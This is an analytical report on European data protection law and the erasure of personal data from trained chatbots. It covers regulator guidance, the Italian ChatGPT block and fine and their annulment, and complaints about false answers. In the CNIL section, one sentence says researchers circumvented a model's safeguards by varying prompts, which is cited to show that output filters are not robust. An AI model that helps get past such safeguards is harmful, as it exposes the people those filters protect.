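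The authorities' main guidance treats removal from the weights as the full remedy, but allows weaker measures where removal is not feasible or would cost too much. It contains no technical test for erasure that a developer could run. Which weaker measures are acceptable depends on the kind of data and on which authority's guidance applies.

### Health data in a scraped corpus

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* contain the most detailed list of measures. They cover private companies that collect text from the web to train generative models, or that pay someone else to collect it. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 for public consultation, which closed on 30 October. The published text is still the consultation version, so the wording may change.

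In paragraph 60, the EDPB concedes that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It makes this point while describing the harm that scraping can do, and worse consequences for the people in the data weaken a developer's case for relying on legitimate interest. The difficulty of deletion is therefore a reason to be careful about training on the data at all, rather than an excuse for not deleting it.

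Safeguards can help a developer pass the balancing test. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join before any scraping, a right to object without giving reasons, and removing duplicates to limit memorisation. It gives the example of a company that uses only freely accessible text that people have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights "when reidentification is possible". Such a company would generally pass the test.

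Special categories of data are harder to justify, because legitimate interest is not among the exemptions from Article 9's prohibition on using them. A crawler that collects millions of pages will pick up some health data whatever the developer intends. On a strict reading, that would make most large-scale scraping unlawful. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem with search engines in 2019 and held that the prohibition applies to them within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to an AI developer if its processing resembles a search engine's, if it collects special categories only incidentally, and if it cannot readily tell beforehand whether they are in the material. The developer must then take at least these measures:

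- Before collection, it sets precise criteria and filters, and excludes types of website that typically contain such data.
- After collection, it deletes special category data from its datasets as soon as it identifies them. This includes deletion on request, if the request plausibly indicates that the data fall under Article 9.
- During development, it works to prevent extraction from the model, tests the model's resistance to privacy attacks, and adds output filters.
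- After development, it monitors the outputs constantly. If special category data appear, it acts immediately to stop them, for example by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts.

In the longer term, the EDPB expects developers to consider machine unlearning, or another process with the same effect. The draft's wording is garbled, stating that unlearning "should also be considered is necessary". If the EDPB meant "if necessary", a developer with a working filter could perhaps leave the weights alone indefinitely, whereas "as necessary" would make the filter a temporary measure. The EDPB adds that unlearning algorithms may become an alternative to filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data from a model.

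This sets a higher bar for unlearning than for filtering. The developer must show that its filters are effective and check them regularly, but the EDPB does not ask it to guarantee that they catch everything. An unlearning method has to guarantee deletion before it can replace a filter. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect people now, since they would be worse off if a developer switched off its filter after an unreliable attempt at unlearning. But it also gives developers little regulatory incentive to try an imperfect method when they could keep filtering.

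The four measures apply only to special categories of data. In Dahl's case, they would cover the forum post about her depression. The company might reply that Article 9 exempts data a person has manifestly made public, and that she did this by signing the post with her own name. That would depend largely on whether the forum was open to everyone. The newspaper's story about her quarrel with a business partner is ordinary personal data, for which the draft has no equivalent list. Oddly, this gives the company clearer support for filtering her illness than her quarrel.

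The EDPB wrote the list to decide when training is lawful under Article 9, and ordinary data do not raise that problem. But Dahl wants to know what the company must do about her request. If the company took all the measures, she could no longer argue that it had breached Article 9, and would lose one route to erasure. She could still object to the processing because of her particular situation. The draft does not settle whether a filter would be enough if her objection succeeded.

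### The French answer to individual requests

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, directly addresses requests like Dahl's in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, guidance dated 5 January 2026. Under this guidance, people can exercise their rights against a training corpus and also against the model itself, unless the model is anonymous by the EDPB's test. The CNIL considers large language models trained on public sources generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures.

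It regards requests about the corpus as much like requests about any other large dataset. For models, it calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions". The developer has to weigh the sensitivity of the data, and the harm that disclosing them would do, against the burden of complying. This includes the computing power, money, staff time and environmental cost of retraining. The CNIL gives two contrasting examples:

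- A public figure asks to disappear from a large language model that correctly informs users about the functions of public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- An insurance company's model, trained on real cases, reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim when users ask certain questions. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person did not object to the use of the data for training.

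Dahl falls somewhere between the two. Her data are in a very large model, like the public figure's, but she is a private person and the model reveals an illness. The CNIL also counts harm from false statements, such as a model wrongly attributing misconduct to someone. The model's false statement that she lost her licence would therefore strengthen her case.

The CNIL identifies two main techniques, retraining and filtering. Retraining is more effective because it removes the data from the model itself. The developer then supplies the new version to its users, if necessary under a contract that requires them to update. It can handle requests together in a periodic retraining, but the normal deadline still applies and is at most three months, including the extension. If no retraining will take place in that time, the developer can use filters until the next one.

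If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts filters as a longer-term measure, provided the developer can show that they are effective and robust. It uses "robust" to mean that nobody can circumvent them. Few filters would meet that standard if it were taken literally, since researchers got past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards by varying the prompt.

The CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained. A general rule might use software to replace names in an answer with pseudonyms. A blacklist has to be kept secure, and its effects on the model's outputs can help an outsider work out who is on it. But general rules are suitable only where producing personal data is not the purpose of the service. A chatbot that replaced every name could not answer a question about the French president, so its developer might have to fall back on a blacklist.

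The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that when the British regulator asked for views on erasure, developers and industry bodies mainly thought retraining impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted companies to handle erasure in the application, particularly with output filters. The CNIL accepts much of their argument about cost, but it requires the developer to justify the choice for each request and does not treat a filter as equivalent to deletion.

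The legal basis for considering cost is debatable. None of the exceptions in Article 17(3) mentions it. The CNIL reasons that a claim to erasure mostly follows from a successful objection, and that an objection can fail if the controller has compelling legitimate grounds. But Article 21 requires compelling grounds for the processing itself, not for avoiding the expense of stopping it. A claim to erasure based on unlawful processing doesn't involve weighing interests at all. On the other hand, the CNIL also invokes the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, and courts often have to balance Charter rights against each other. The question matters most when an authority tries to compel retraining.

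In its guidance, the French regulator CNIL warns that developers may later have to grant erasure requests they can now refuse, if methods for identifying people in models or for unlearning improve. A company would therefore presumably have to keep a record of the people it had turned down, or rely on them to ask again. It should also explain how it understood the request. If it has deleted Dahl's post from the corpus but left the model unchanged, it should say so.

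For technical methods, the CNIL refers developers to its own article on machine unlearning and to a report that the EDPB commissioned from an outside expert. That report, *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (2025), surveys techniques for rectification and erasure. The expert submitted it in March 2024, and it appeared in January 2025. It does not have the standing of guidelines that the authorities have adopted together, so a developer that uses one of its methods cannot assume that it has complied. More than two years after the expert submitted the report, the EDPB's draft on scraping still described guaranteed unlearning as something that might become possible.

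### Orders up to deleting the model

An authority can also act without a request. EDPB Opinion 28/2024, which contains the test for anonymous models, describes what authorities can do when a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully. They can impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

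Any such order must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. Authorities may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could remedy the infringement by other means, such as retraining. That authorities can consider cost when choosing a sanction gives some support to the CNIL's approach, although choosing a sanction is different from deciding whether a person has a right.

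Deleting the model is the most severe of these measures. Scrapping a service with hundreds of millions of users to erase one physiotherapist's data would be hard to defend as proportionate. Deletion becomes more plausible if the developer had no legal ground for most of its training data. People like Dahl would then benefit from an order that none of them could have obtained alone.

If an authority orders a developer to delete training data and the model retains them, the developer cannot keep processing those data by running the model. Without such an order, the unlawful training still counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interest to operate the model. National law may be stricter. Under the Italian data protection code, for example, nobody may use data that a controller has processed in breach of the rules.

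The opinion also suggests ways for developers to avoid this situation. They can wait for a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights while deletion is still easy. They can grant erasure even when none of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies. They can also let people report that a model has memorised their data, with instructions for reproducing the output, so that the developer can check the claim and consider unlearning. When an authority weighs the interests, these voluntary measures count in the developer's favour, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not.

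### When the company cannot find the person

The CNIL's balancing starts only after the company has established that the model contains the person's data. The GDPR has a rule for cases where the company cannot do so.

Under Article 11, a controller need not gather extra information just to identify someone if its purposes do not require identification. When it cannot identify the person making a request, it must tell them so if possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless the person provides information that makes identification possible. Under Article 12(2), the controller may refuse on this ground only if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

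The rule makes sense for ordinary records. The CNIL gives the example of a company that has blurred the faces in its photographs. If someone asks the company to delete their pictures, it cannot tell which ones show that person. It would be perverse to make the company keep the unblurred originals just to answer such requests. The exemption encourages controllers to hold less information about people.

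The same rule can become a loophole when applied to a model. A developer cannot point to the weights that hold Dahl's data, so it might claim that it cannot identify her. But the blurring protected her privacy, whereas anyone who types her name into the chatbot may receive an answer about her depression. She would be unable to exercise her rights because of how the model stores her information, even though others could still retrieve it. Developers of larger models would have a better excuse, because those models memorise more and are harder to inspect.

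Article 11 also shifts work onto the person making the request. The CNIL lets the developer of a language model ask her for prompts that, in her view, show that the model has memorised her data. She may not know any, especially if she has never used the chatbot, because the output may have appeared only to other users or may appear only once in a thousand attempts. A developer that cannot identify people also does not have to keep its training data just to handle requests. If it discards the data after training, it loses the easiest way to find out whether she was in it.

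The developer must prove that it cannot identify Dahl, and it can hardly claim this once she has supplied her name, the address of the forum page and a prompt that produces the post. The CNIL tells developers to explain what information would help them identify a person, rather than wait for the person to supply it. It also recommends that developers of generative models establish a procedure for querying the model about a person with carefully chosen prompts. If the training corpus still exists, it may make sense to search it for the person first, then test whether the model can reproduce what it contains about them. If the developer cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell the person that it remains possible.

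It is also unclear whether Article 11 applies to chatbots at all, because it covers only processing whose purposes do not require identifying people. Collecting a training corpus usually meets that condition, since a developer does not need to know whose posts it has collected. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that is supposed to answer questions about named people. The CNIL distinguishes models in which a person's presence is obvious, such as those designed to output personal data from training, from models in which the developer has to assess how likely that presence is. A general chatbot could be in the first group for a prime minister and in the second for Dahl.

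Closing the loophole completely would mean finding everyone in a model, and the surest way to do that would be to build an index of people and what the model can output about each of them. That index would be a more dangerous collection of personal data than the weights. It would be better to require developers to search thoroughly when someone asks, using the details that person provides, and to delete those details afterwards. The CNIL already forbids using them for anything else.

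### Prevention in Ireland

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for much of the industry. It announced in September that it had engaged with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

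The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the regulator influence a product before it processes anyone's data. The report's observations on AI have chapters on transparency, the legal basis for training, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but no separate chapter on erasure.

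This emphasis reflects when the regulator intervenes. If a person objects before training, the developer can leave their data out and has nothing to remove from the weights. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) described several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could read. After discussions with the regulator, which considers such training unlawful, they committed not to. Otherwise, a patient who connected an agent to her email could have put Dahl's letters into a model without either of them realising.

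Keeping personal data out of training costs far less than removing it from a model afterwards, but it does nothing for people whose data are already in a deployed model. It also favours people who know that training is about to happen. Users of a social network may receive a notice and a form, while a former member of a patients' forum probably receives neither. For her, erasure remains the more important right, and the Irish regulator's report offers less help with it than the French guidance does.

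### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c in the GDPR would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new exemption, Article 9(2)(k), would cover special category data that end up in training sets. The Commission did not propose to amend Article 17, but both changes would affect the grounds on which people can invoke it.

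Under the conditions in the Commission's text, developers would have to give people an unconditional right to object, take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and remove any they found in their datasets or models. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The member states' governments changed the package before agreeing their position on 21 October 2026 (Council document ST-14756-2026-INIT). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the result. The provision on legitimate interest is now Article 88 bis. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground. The exemption for special categories covers only data that are in the training material incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete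 them or, if that is technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The Council's text is close to the EDPB's draft guidelines, but it would write an exemption into the law. The draft relies on an analogy with search engines, and the EDPB insists on case-by-case analysis and warns against treating it as a general exemption. Under the draft, developers also have to keep watching for better techniques, and unlearning may eventually replace filters. Cornelißen's account of the Council text mentions no such expectation. Developers might still have to delete the data from the weights once that became possible, since they could no longer claim it was impossible, but a clear duty to review would be better than leaving the question open to argument.

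A duty to delete data once found also depends on the developer looking for it, for example by testing its model for health data. Under the EDPB's draft, a plausible request from the person concerned triggers deletion from the datasets, and a court might well treat such a request as a finding under the new rule too. The developer could then argue that deleting the data from the weights was technically impossible and that its filter was enough.

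If the Council's version became law, Dahl would find it harder to argue that training on her forum post was unlawful, but she would have an express right to keep the post out of the chatbot's answers. The ordinary rules would still apply to the story about the quarrel, so the law would include the odd difference between the two kinds of data in the EDPB's draft.

The governments also want a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. Such data would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. This follows the Court of Justice's ruling on the comments that Deloitte received. A developer that buys a pseudonymised corpus might therefore have no duty to answer erasure requests about it. But if the developer passed the data to someone who could identify the people, the data would become personal again.

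The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in *AI* (2026), its statement on the vote. Its founder, Max Schrems, argues that under the text, the commercial interests of AI companies would generally override the fundamental right to data protection. The group says the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. It also dismisses the text's safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to take technical and organisational measures already apply to such processing.

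The group is right about the safeguards. A reference to Article 21 gives people nothing they do not already have, and it is weaker than the Commission's unconditional right to object. The group's claim that processing for AI would automatically become lawful is more doubtful. Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing of interests, which is part of Article 6(1)(f) itself. If that is correct, an authority could still find that a particular person's interests prevail. But a legislature that names AI training as a legitimate interest is bound to influence how authorities and courts balance those interests.

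In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia also objected that a special exemption for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and could fragment the law. The Austrian group writes that Germany supported the position in the final vote, but Cornelißen, citing the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's main complaint was apparently about trade secret protection, so it may have opposed the package without objecting to the article on AI.

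Supporters see the package as a simplification that leaves the level of protection intact. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government chaired the negotiations, said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Businesses are expected to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). There is also a legal argument that an express rule would end the dispute over whether developers may rely on legitimate interest and let them plan accordingly. Most already rely on it, and the EDPB accepted in 2024 that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest.

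The proposal still has to get through the European Parliament. Ströbele Romero reported in early October that its political groups were far apart (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Cornelißen, citing netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission would follow.

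## What have European authorities required of chatbot providers?

European authorities can order a developer to delete a model, but none is known to have ordered a chatbot provider to do so. Since 2023 they have blocked services, fined companies, gone to court and persuaded firms to drop training plans. They have also received complaints from people in much the same position as Hanne Dahl. Italy was the first to act against ChatGPT and went further than any other country.

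### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond the bug. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's reasons were that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, that it had no apparent legal basis for training on the data, that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, and that nothing stopped children from signing up. The Decoder (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy.

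Twelve days later the authority set its terms for lifting the block. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by the end of that month. Four concerned the rights to object, to correction and to erasure:

- OpenAI had to offer an online tool for objecting to its use of personal data from third parties in training and in running the service. The tool had to be open to people who had never used ChatGPT.
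- If it relied on legitimate interest to train on users' own data, it had to give them an easily accessible tool for objecting to that as well.
- It had to offer a tool for correcting personal data that ChatGPT got wrong or, "where this is not possible according to state-of-the-art technology", for erasing the data.
- It had to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data for training and that they could have the data erased.

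Erasure is an odd fallback for correction, because correcting a fact in a model involves removing the old version. If OpenAI could not overwrite a wrong date of birth in the weights, it could hardly delete the date from them either. The condition makes more sense if erasure meant something easier, such as removing the date from the training corpus or keeping it out of ChatGPT's answers, but the Garante did not specify which.

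OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had put a form online for objections and deletion requests and was still researching how to make corrections. ChatGPT returned to Italy, and the authority announced the same day that the company had cooperated, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali in November 2023 that it handled the requests by correcting inaccuracies where possible, for example by fine-tuning, according to the authority's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Where that was not enough, it said, it excluded the person's information from ChatGPT's output. It said it had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures. For deletion, it pointed to the online form and briefly described the procedure.

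Fine-tuning changes the weights, so some corrections may have reached the model. But OpenAI chose that method itself, and the order did not require the company to show that the old information had been removed. The Garante neither approved nor rejected the arrangement.

### The €15 million fine

The block was a provisional measure, and the inquiry continued behind it. On 2 November 2024 the Garante declared OpenAI's processing unlawful and fined it €15 million, about 1.58% of its turnover in 2023. The sum had three parts:

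- €9 million covered three linked infringements. OpenAI could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT, it had told people too little (and non-users nothing at all), and it had not verified users' ages.
- €5.68 million was for the information campaign. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and some notices without first agreeing the content with the authority, which thought them unlikely to reach enough people.
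- €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the data breach. OpenAI had notified the Irish regulator instead.

The Garante objected that OpenAI could not show it had settled its legal basis for training in time, because the first draft of its assessment dated from February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it starts processing personal data, whether or not its product succeeds. The decision did not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis for training a language model.

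The Garante's decision did not order OpenAI to delete any part of the training corpus, or to change or delete the model, even though unlawful processing is a ground for erasure under Article 17. The Garante reasoned that it had already imposed corrective measures in April 2023. It added only a second information campaign, lasting six months, to teach Italians about their rights to object and to erasure. OpenAI would then have to report how it was honouring those rights. The decision also came about six weeks before the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which listed deletion of a model among the measures available to authorities.

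ChatGPT sometimes generated false information about people, and the Garante did not decide whether this breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Of the accusations before it, this one matters most to someone in Dahl's position. The authority called the question far from resolved, treated the infringement as continuing, and sent the file to Ireland.

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) is a law-journal report on the fine. OpenAI challenged the decision, and filing the challenge automatically suspended the second campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

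### The one-stop shop

The court annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, each national authority is normally responsible for its own territory. But if a company processes data across borders and has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment takes the lead. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. It spares the company a separate investigation in every country and is supposed to prevent contradictory orders.

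Dahl could complain about OpenAI in Denmark, in Danish. The Danish authority would pass the file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The DPC would investigate, draft a decision and send it to the other authorities concerned, which would have four weeks to object. If they could not agree, the EDPB would settle the dispute with a binding decision. If the authorities rejected her complaint, the Danish authority would issue the rejection so she could challenge it in a Danish court.

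A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and answers to every national authority separately. OpenAI was in this position when the Garante blocked ChatGPT. It had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach, but the DPC did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment until 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal sanctions procedure.

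The Garante therefore sent Ireland the infringements that were still going on, such as the inaccurate answers, and kept those it regarded as complete before February 2024, such as the failure to report the breach. OpenAI argued that the whole case should have gone there.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, agreed with OpenAI. It relied on a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion that it considered an authoritative guide. According to that opinion, if a company sets up its main or only EU establishment while a case is pending, the case goes to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, but the judge replied that "mainly" did not limit the opinion to them.

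The judge also saw practical problems with making competence depend on whether an infringement was complete. A court would have to examine the merits to decide which authority was competent to examine them, and one case could be split between several authorities, as this one had been. Other authorities with open files on ChatGPT had sent them to Ireland after February 2024, which the judge took as confirmation.

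The court considered only the first of the ten grounds OpenAI put forward. It did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it had informed people properly, or whether the fine was proportionate. The annulment therefore does not show that ChatGPT complied with the GDPR. It also did not affect the April 2023 order, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case, so the requirement to offer tools for objection, correction and erasure did not change.

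Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga were not persuaded by the court's reasoning, which was published in May 2026. Their article, *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), describes an enforcement gap covering ChatGPT's launch period. The court held that Italy had lost its competence, but it did not hold that Ireland had gained competence over events before February 2024. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of their argument, probably no authority can act on those events. They want the Court of Justice to settle the question. They also think other companies could copy the method by launching without a European establishment, then creating a genuine one in a convenient country before any authority has finished its work.

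This criticism seems right about completed infringements, such as the unreported breach. It is weaker for the model itself, because OpenAI continued to run ChatGPT after February 2024 and the DPC clearly has jurisdiction over what the company has done since. In an emergency, an authority can also impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months, even when another authority has the lead.

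The judgment is a first-instance ruling by a single judge. In June 2026, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which reviews points of law. If an appeal succeeded, OpenAI could presumably still contest the fine on the other nine grounds.

### Two complaints about false answers

Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb also raise the question of accuracy that the Garante sent to Ireland. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure who asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had repeatedly given for them. According to noyb, OpenAI refused because it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them.

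The group complained to the Austrian authority and asked it to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine. The authority passed the complaint to Ireland that September. An order to correct the date would have directly raised the question of whether OpenAI had to change the model's weights, because the company said it could withhold a wrong answer but not correct it.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian authority, which applies the GDPR even though Norway is outside the EU. This complaint, too, is now with the Irish DPC.

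The Norwegian complaint went further than any order has in seeking changes to the model itself. Besides a fine, noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it would no longer produce inaccurate results about Holmen. ChatGPT could by then search the web, and it no longer called him a murderer. The group argued that the false information might still remain in the model, and that a company cannot comply by hiding data from users while still processing it internally.

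Before granting that request, the DPC would have to decide whether the invented story is in the weights, and whether its mixture of true and false details shows that the model learned something about Holmen's family. It would also have to decide what OpenAI must show after fine-tuning.

Both complaints went to Ireland's data protection authority. The GDPR lets a local authority handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, unless the lead authority takes it over. An invented crime attributed to one Norwegian is arguably such a case, but ChatGPT generates answers about people the same way everywhere, and an order to change the model would affect users across Europe.

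### The ChatGPT taskforce

While these cases continued, the national authorities tried to agree on a common approach. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT, which reported in May 2024. The report contains only preliminary views because the national investigations were still open.

The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as fact. OpenAI must therefore explain that ChatGPT generates text from probabilities and that its answers may be unreliable, though this warning does not exempt the company from the principle of accuracy. The taskforce also said that a company cannot justify non-compliance by claiming that compliance is technically impossible.

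The taskforce's report does not resolve Dahl's problem, because it does not define what erasure would mean for a trained model. The taskforce observed that OpenAI encouraged people to request erasure when it could not correct their data, much as the Garante had allowed. The principle that impossibility is no excuse seems to help Dahl, but it can be read in two ways. It could mean that OpenAI must remove false information from the weights or stop using the model, or that it must find some other way to protect people, such as blocking the answer.

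Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. The Polish case began when the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented details of his life. As of March 2026, none of the authorities involved had issued the expected final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, although a representative of one had told the article's author that its decision on OpenAI was ready.

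### X and Meta in Ireland

The Irish DPC has dealt with large companies mainly by stopping or changing their training plans. Its most forceful action was against X, the social network whose owner also develops the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on its European users' public posts. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before.

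X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made the suspension permanent, and the case ended without a judgment on whether the training had been lawful. The agreement protected users whose posts X had collected but not yet used. But stopping use of the posts, or even deleting them, would not change a version of Grok that X had already trained on them.

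The DPC then opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train the Grok models. Unlike the settlement, an inquiry can end in a finding of infringement and a corrective order, which could apply to an existing model. In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that users had generated with Grok.

Later that year, the DPC intervened over Grok Bot, an AI agent that collects information about third parties while carrying out tasks for its users. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing Politico, reported on 17 November that X had used this information to train AI models. The DPC called the practice a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the training. Gerke, in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, describes the halt as provisional.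 It came less than three weeks before the DPC's general statement on AI agents, in which other companies had committed not to train on private messages, whereas X had already used the data it collected. The suspension alone gives the third parties no evidence that their information has been removed from the models.

Meta planned to train its language models on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, before training began, it agreed to pause the plan in the EU and the wider European Economic Area after intensive discussions with the DPC. During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form, de-identified data, and output filters. The DPC asked it to report on how well these safeguards were working.

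At the same time, a German consumer organisation sought an urgent injunction to stop the training. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, holding after a summary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. Neither the regulator nor the court required Meta to be able to remove a person's data from the finished model, so an objection made after training would not necessarily affect models already in use.

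### Was the ChatGPT fine Europe's only one?

After the Court of Rome's judgment, commentators wrongly described the overturned fine as Europe's only one for generative AI. Cross-Border Data Forum made a narrower claim that may well be right, calling the decision the only final enforcement action concerning "the period of the launch of generative AI to the public".

Replika is a chatbot that offers users a virtual friend or partner. The Garante blocked its American developer, Luka, from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, almost two months before it blocked ChatGPT. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Much as it had with OpenAI, it found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for the processing, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. The authority ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and opened a separate investigation into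 how the company had trained its language model.

The Replika decision seems to count as a generative AI fine, because the chatbot generates its replies and its developer, Luka, needs a legal ground for using the conversations. The Court of Rome's reasoning would not obviously help Luka. The one-stop shop protects a company only once it has an establishment in the EU, and an American company without one has to deal with the Garante directly.

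In July 2026, four months after its ChatGPT fine was overturned, the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000 over Character.AI, a service where users create and chat with virtual characters, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The authority criticised the company's privacy notices, safeguards for minors and age checks. It also found that the company had carried out an impact assessment and appointed an EU representative too late (Radiocor, 2026). Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, which explains why Italy could act here but not against OpenAI.

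Any European authority can fine a small American company that has no European office if the authority's residents use the company's chatbot, while OpenAI, which has many more users, faces one lead regulator in Dublin. Neither fine changed the models' weights, so the small companies' customers are no better off when it comes to erasure.

The measures against the Chinese company DeepSeek concerned access to its service. In January 2025 the Garante barred it from processing the data of people in Italy, after the company said that it did not operate there and was not subject to European law. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. In June 2025 the Berlin data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the company was sending users' data to China without showing that the data were adequately protected there.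 Apple and Google then had to decide whether to remove the app.

Blocking an app can protect people who would have entered private information into it, but it does little for people whose names were in the training data. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone in Italy can still get a copy and run it without the company's service.

### Weak enforcement, or law by negotiation?

One can read this record as a failure. Nearly four years after the Garante blocked ChatGPT, the resulting fine no longer stands, and the other national investigations have been absorbed into a procedure run from Dublin. The Austrian complaint about a wrong date of birth took months just to reach the right regulator. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. It also quotes noyb's claim that the DPC has collected 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies,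 many of which are still before the courts. In September 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its data protection commissioners, which did not reassure critics.

Christakis and Monga's analysis is the best support for this reading, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A careful regulator can reach a plausible conclusion and still lose the whole case if the company opens an office elsewhere first. GDPR fines can also be overturned on other grounds. Around the time of the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely upheld the findings of infringement but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

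The other reading focuses on what companies changed. Within about a month of the Italian block, OpenAI had published a notice about training, let people object and introduced an age gate. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that it made these changes because a regulator forced it to, not because of a fine. Meta waited almost a year and returned with a different plan. X gave up part of its training material within weeks, which a contested fine would hardly have achieved. Changing a company's training plan also protects millions of people who would never have filed a complaint. The DPC's pause with Meta led to the first common European opinion on AI models.

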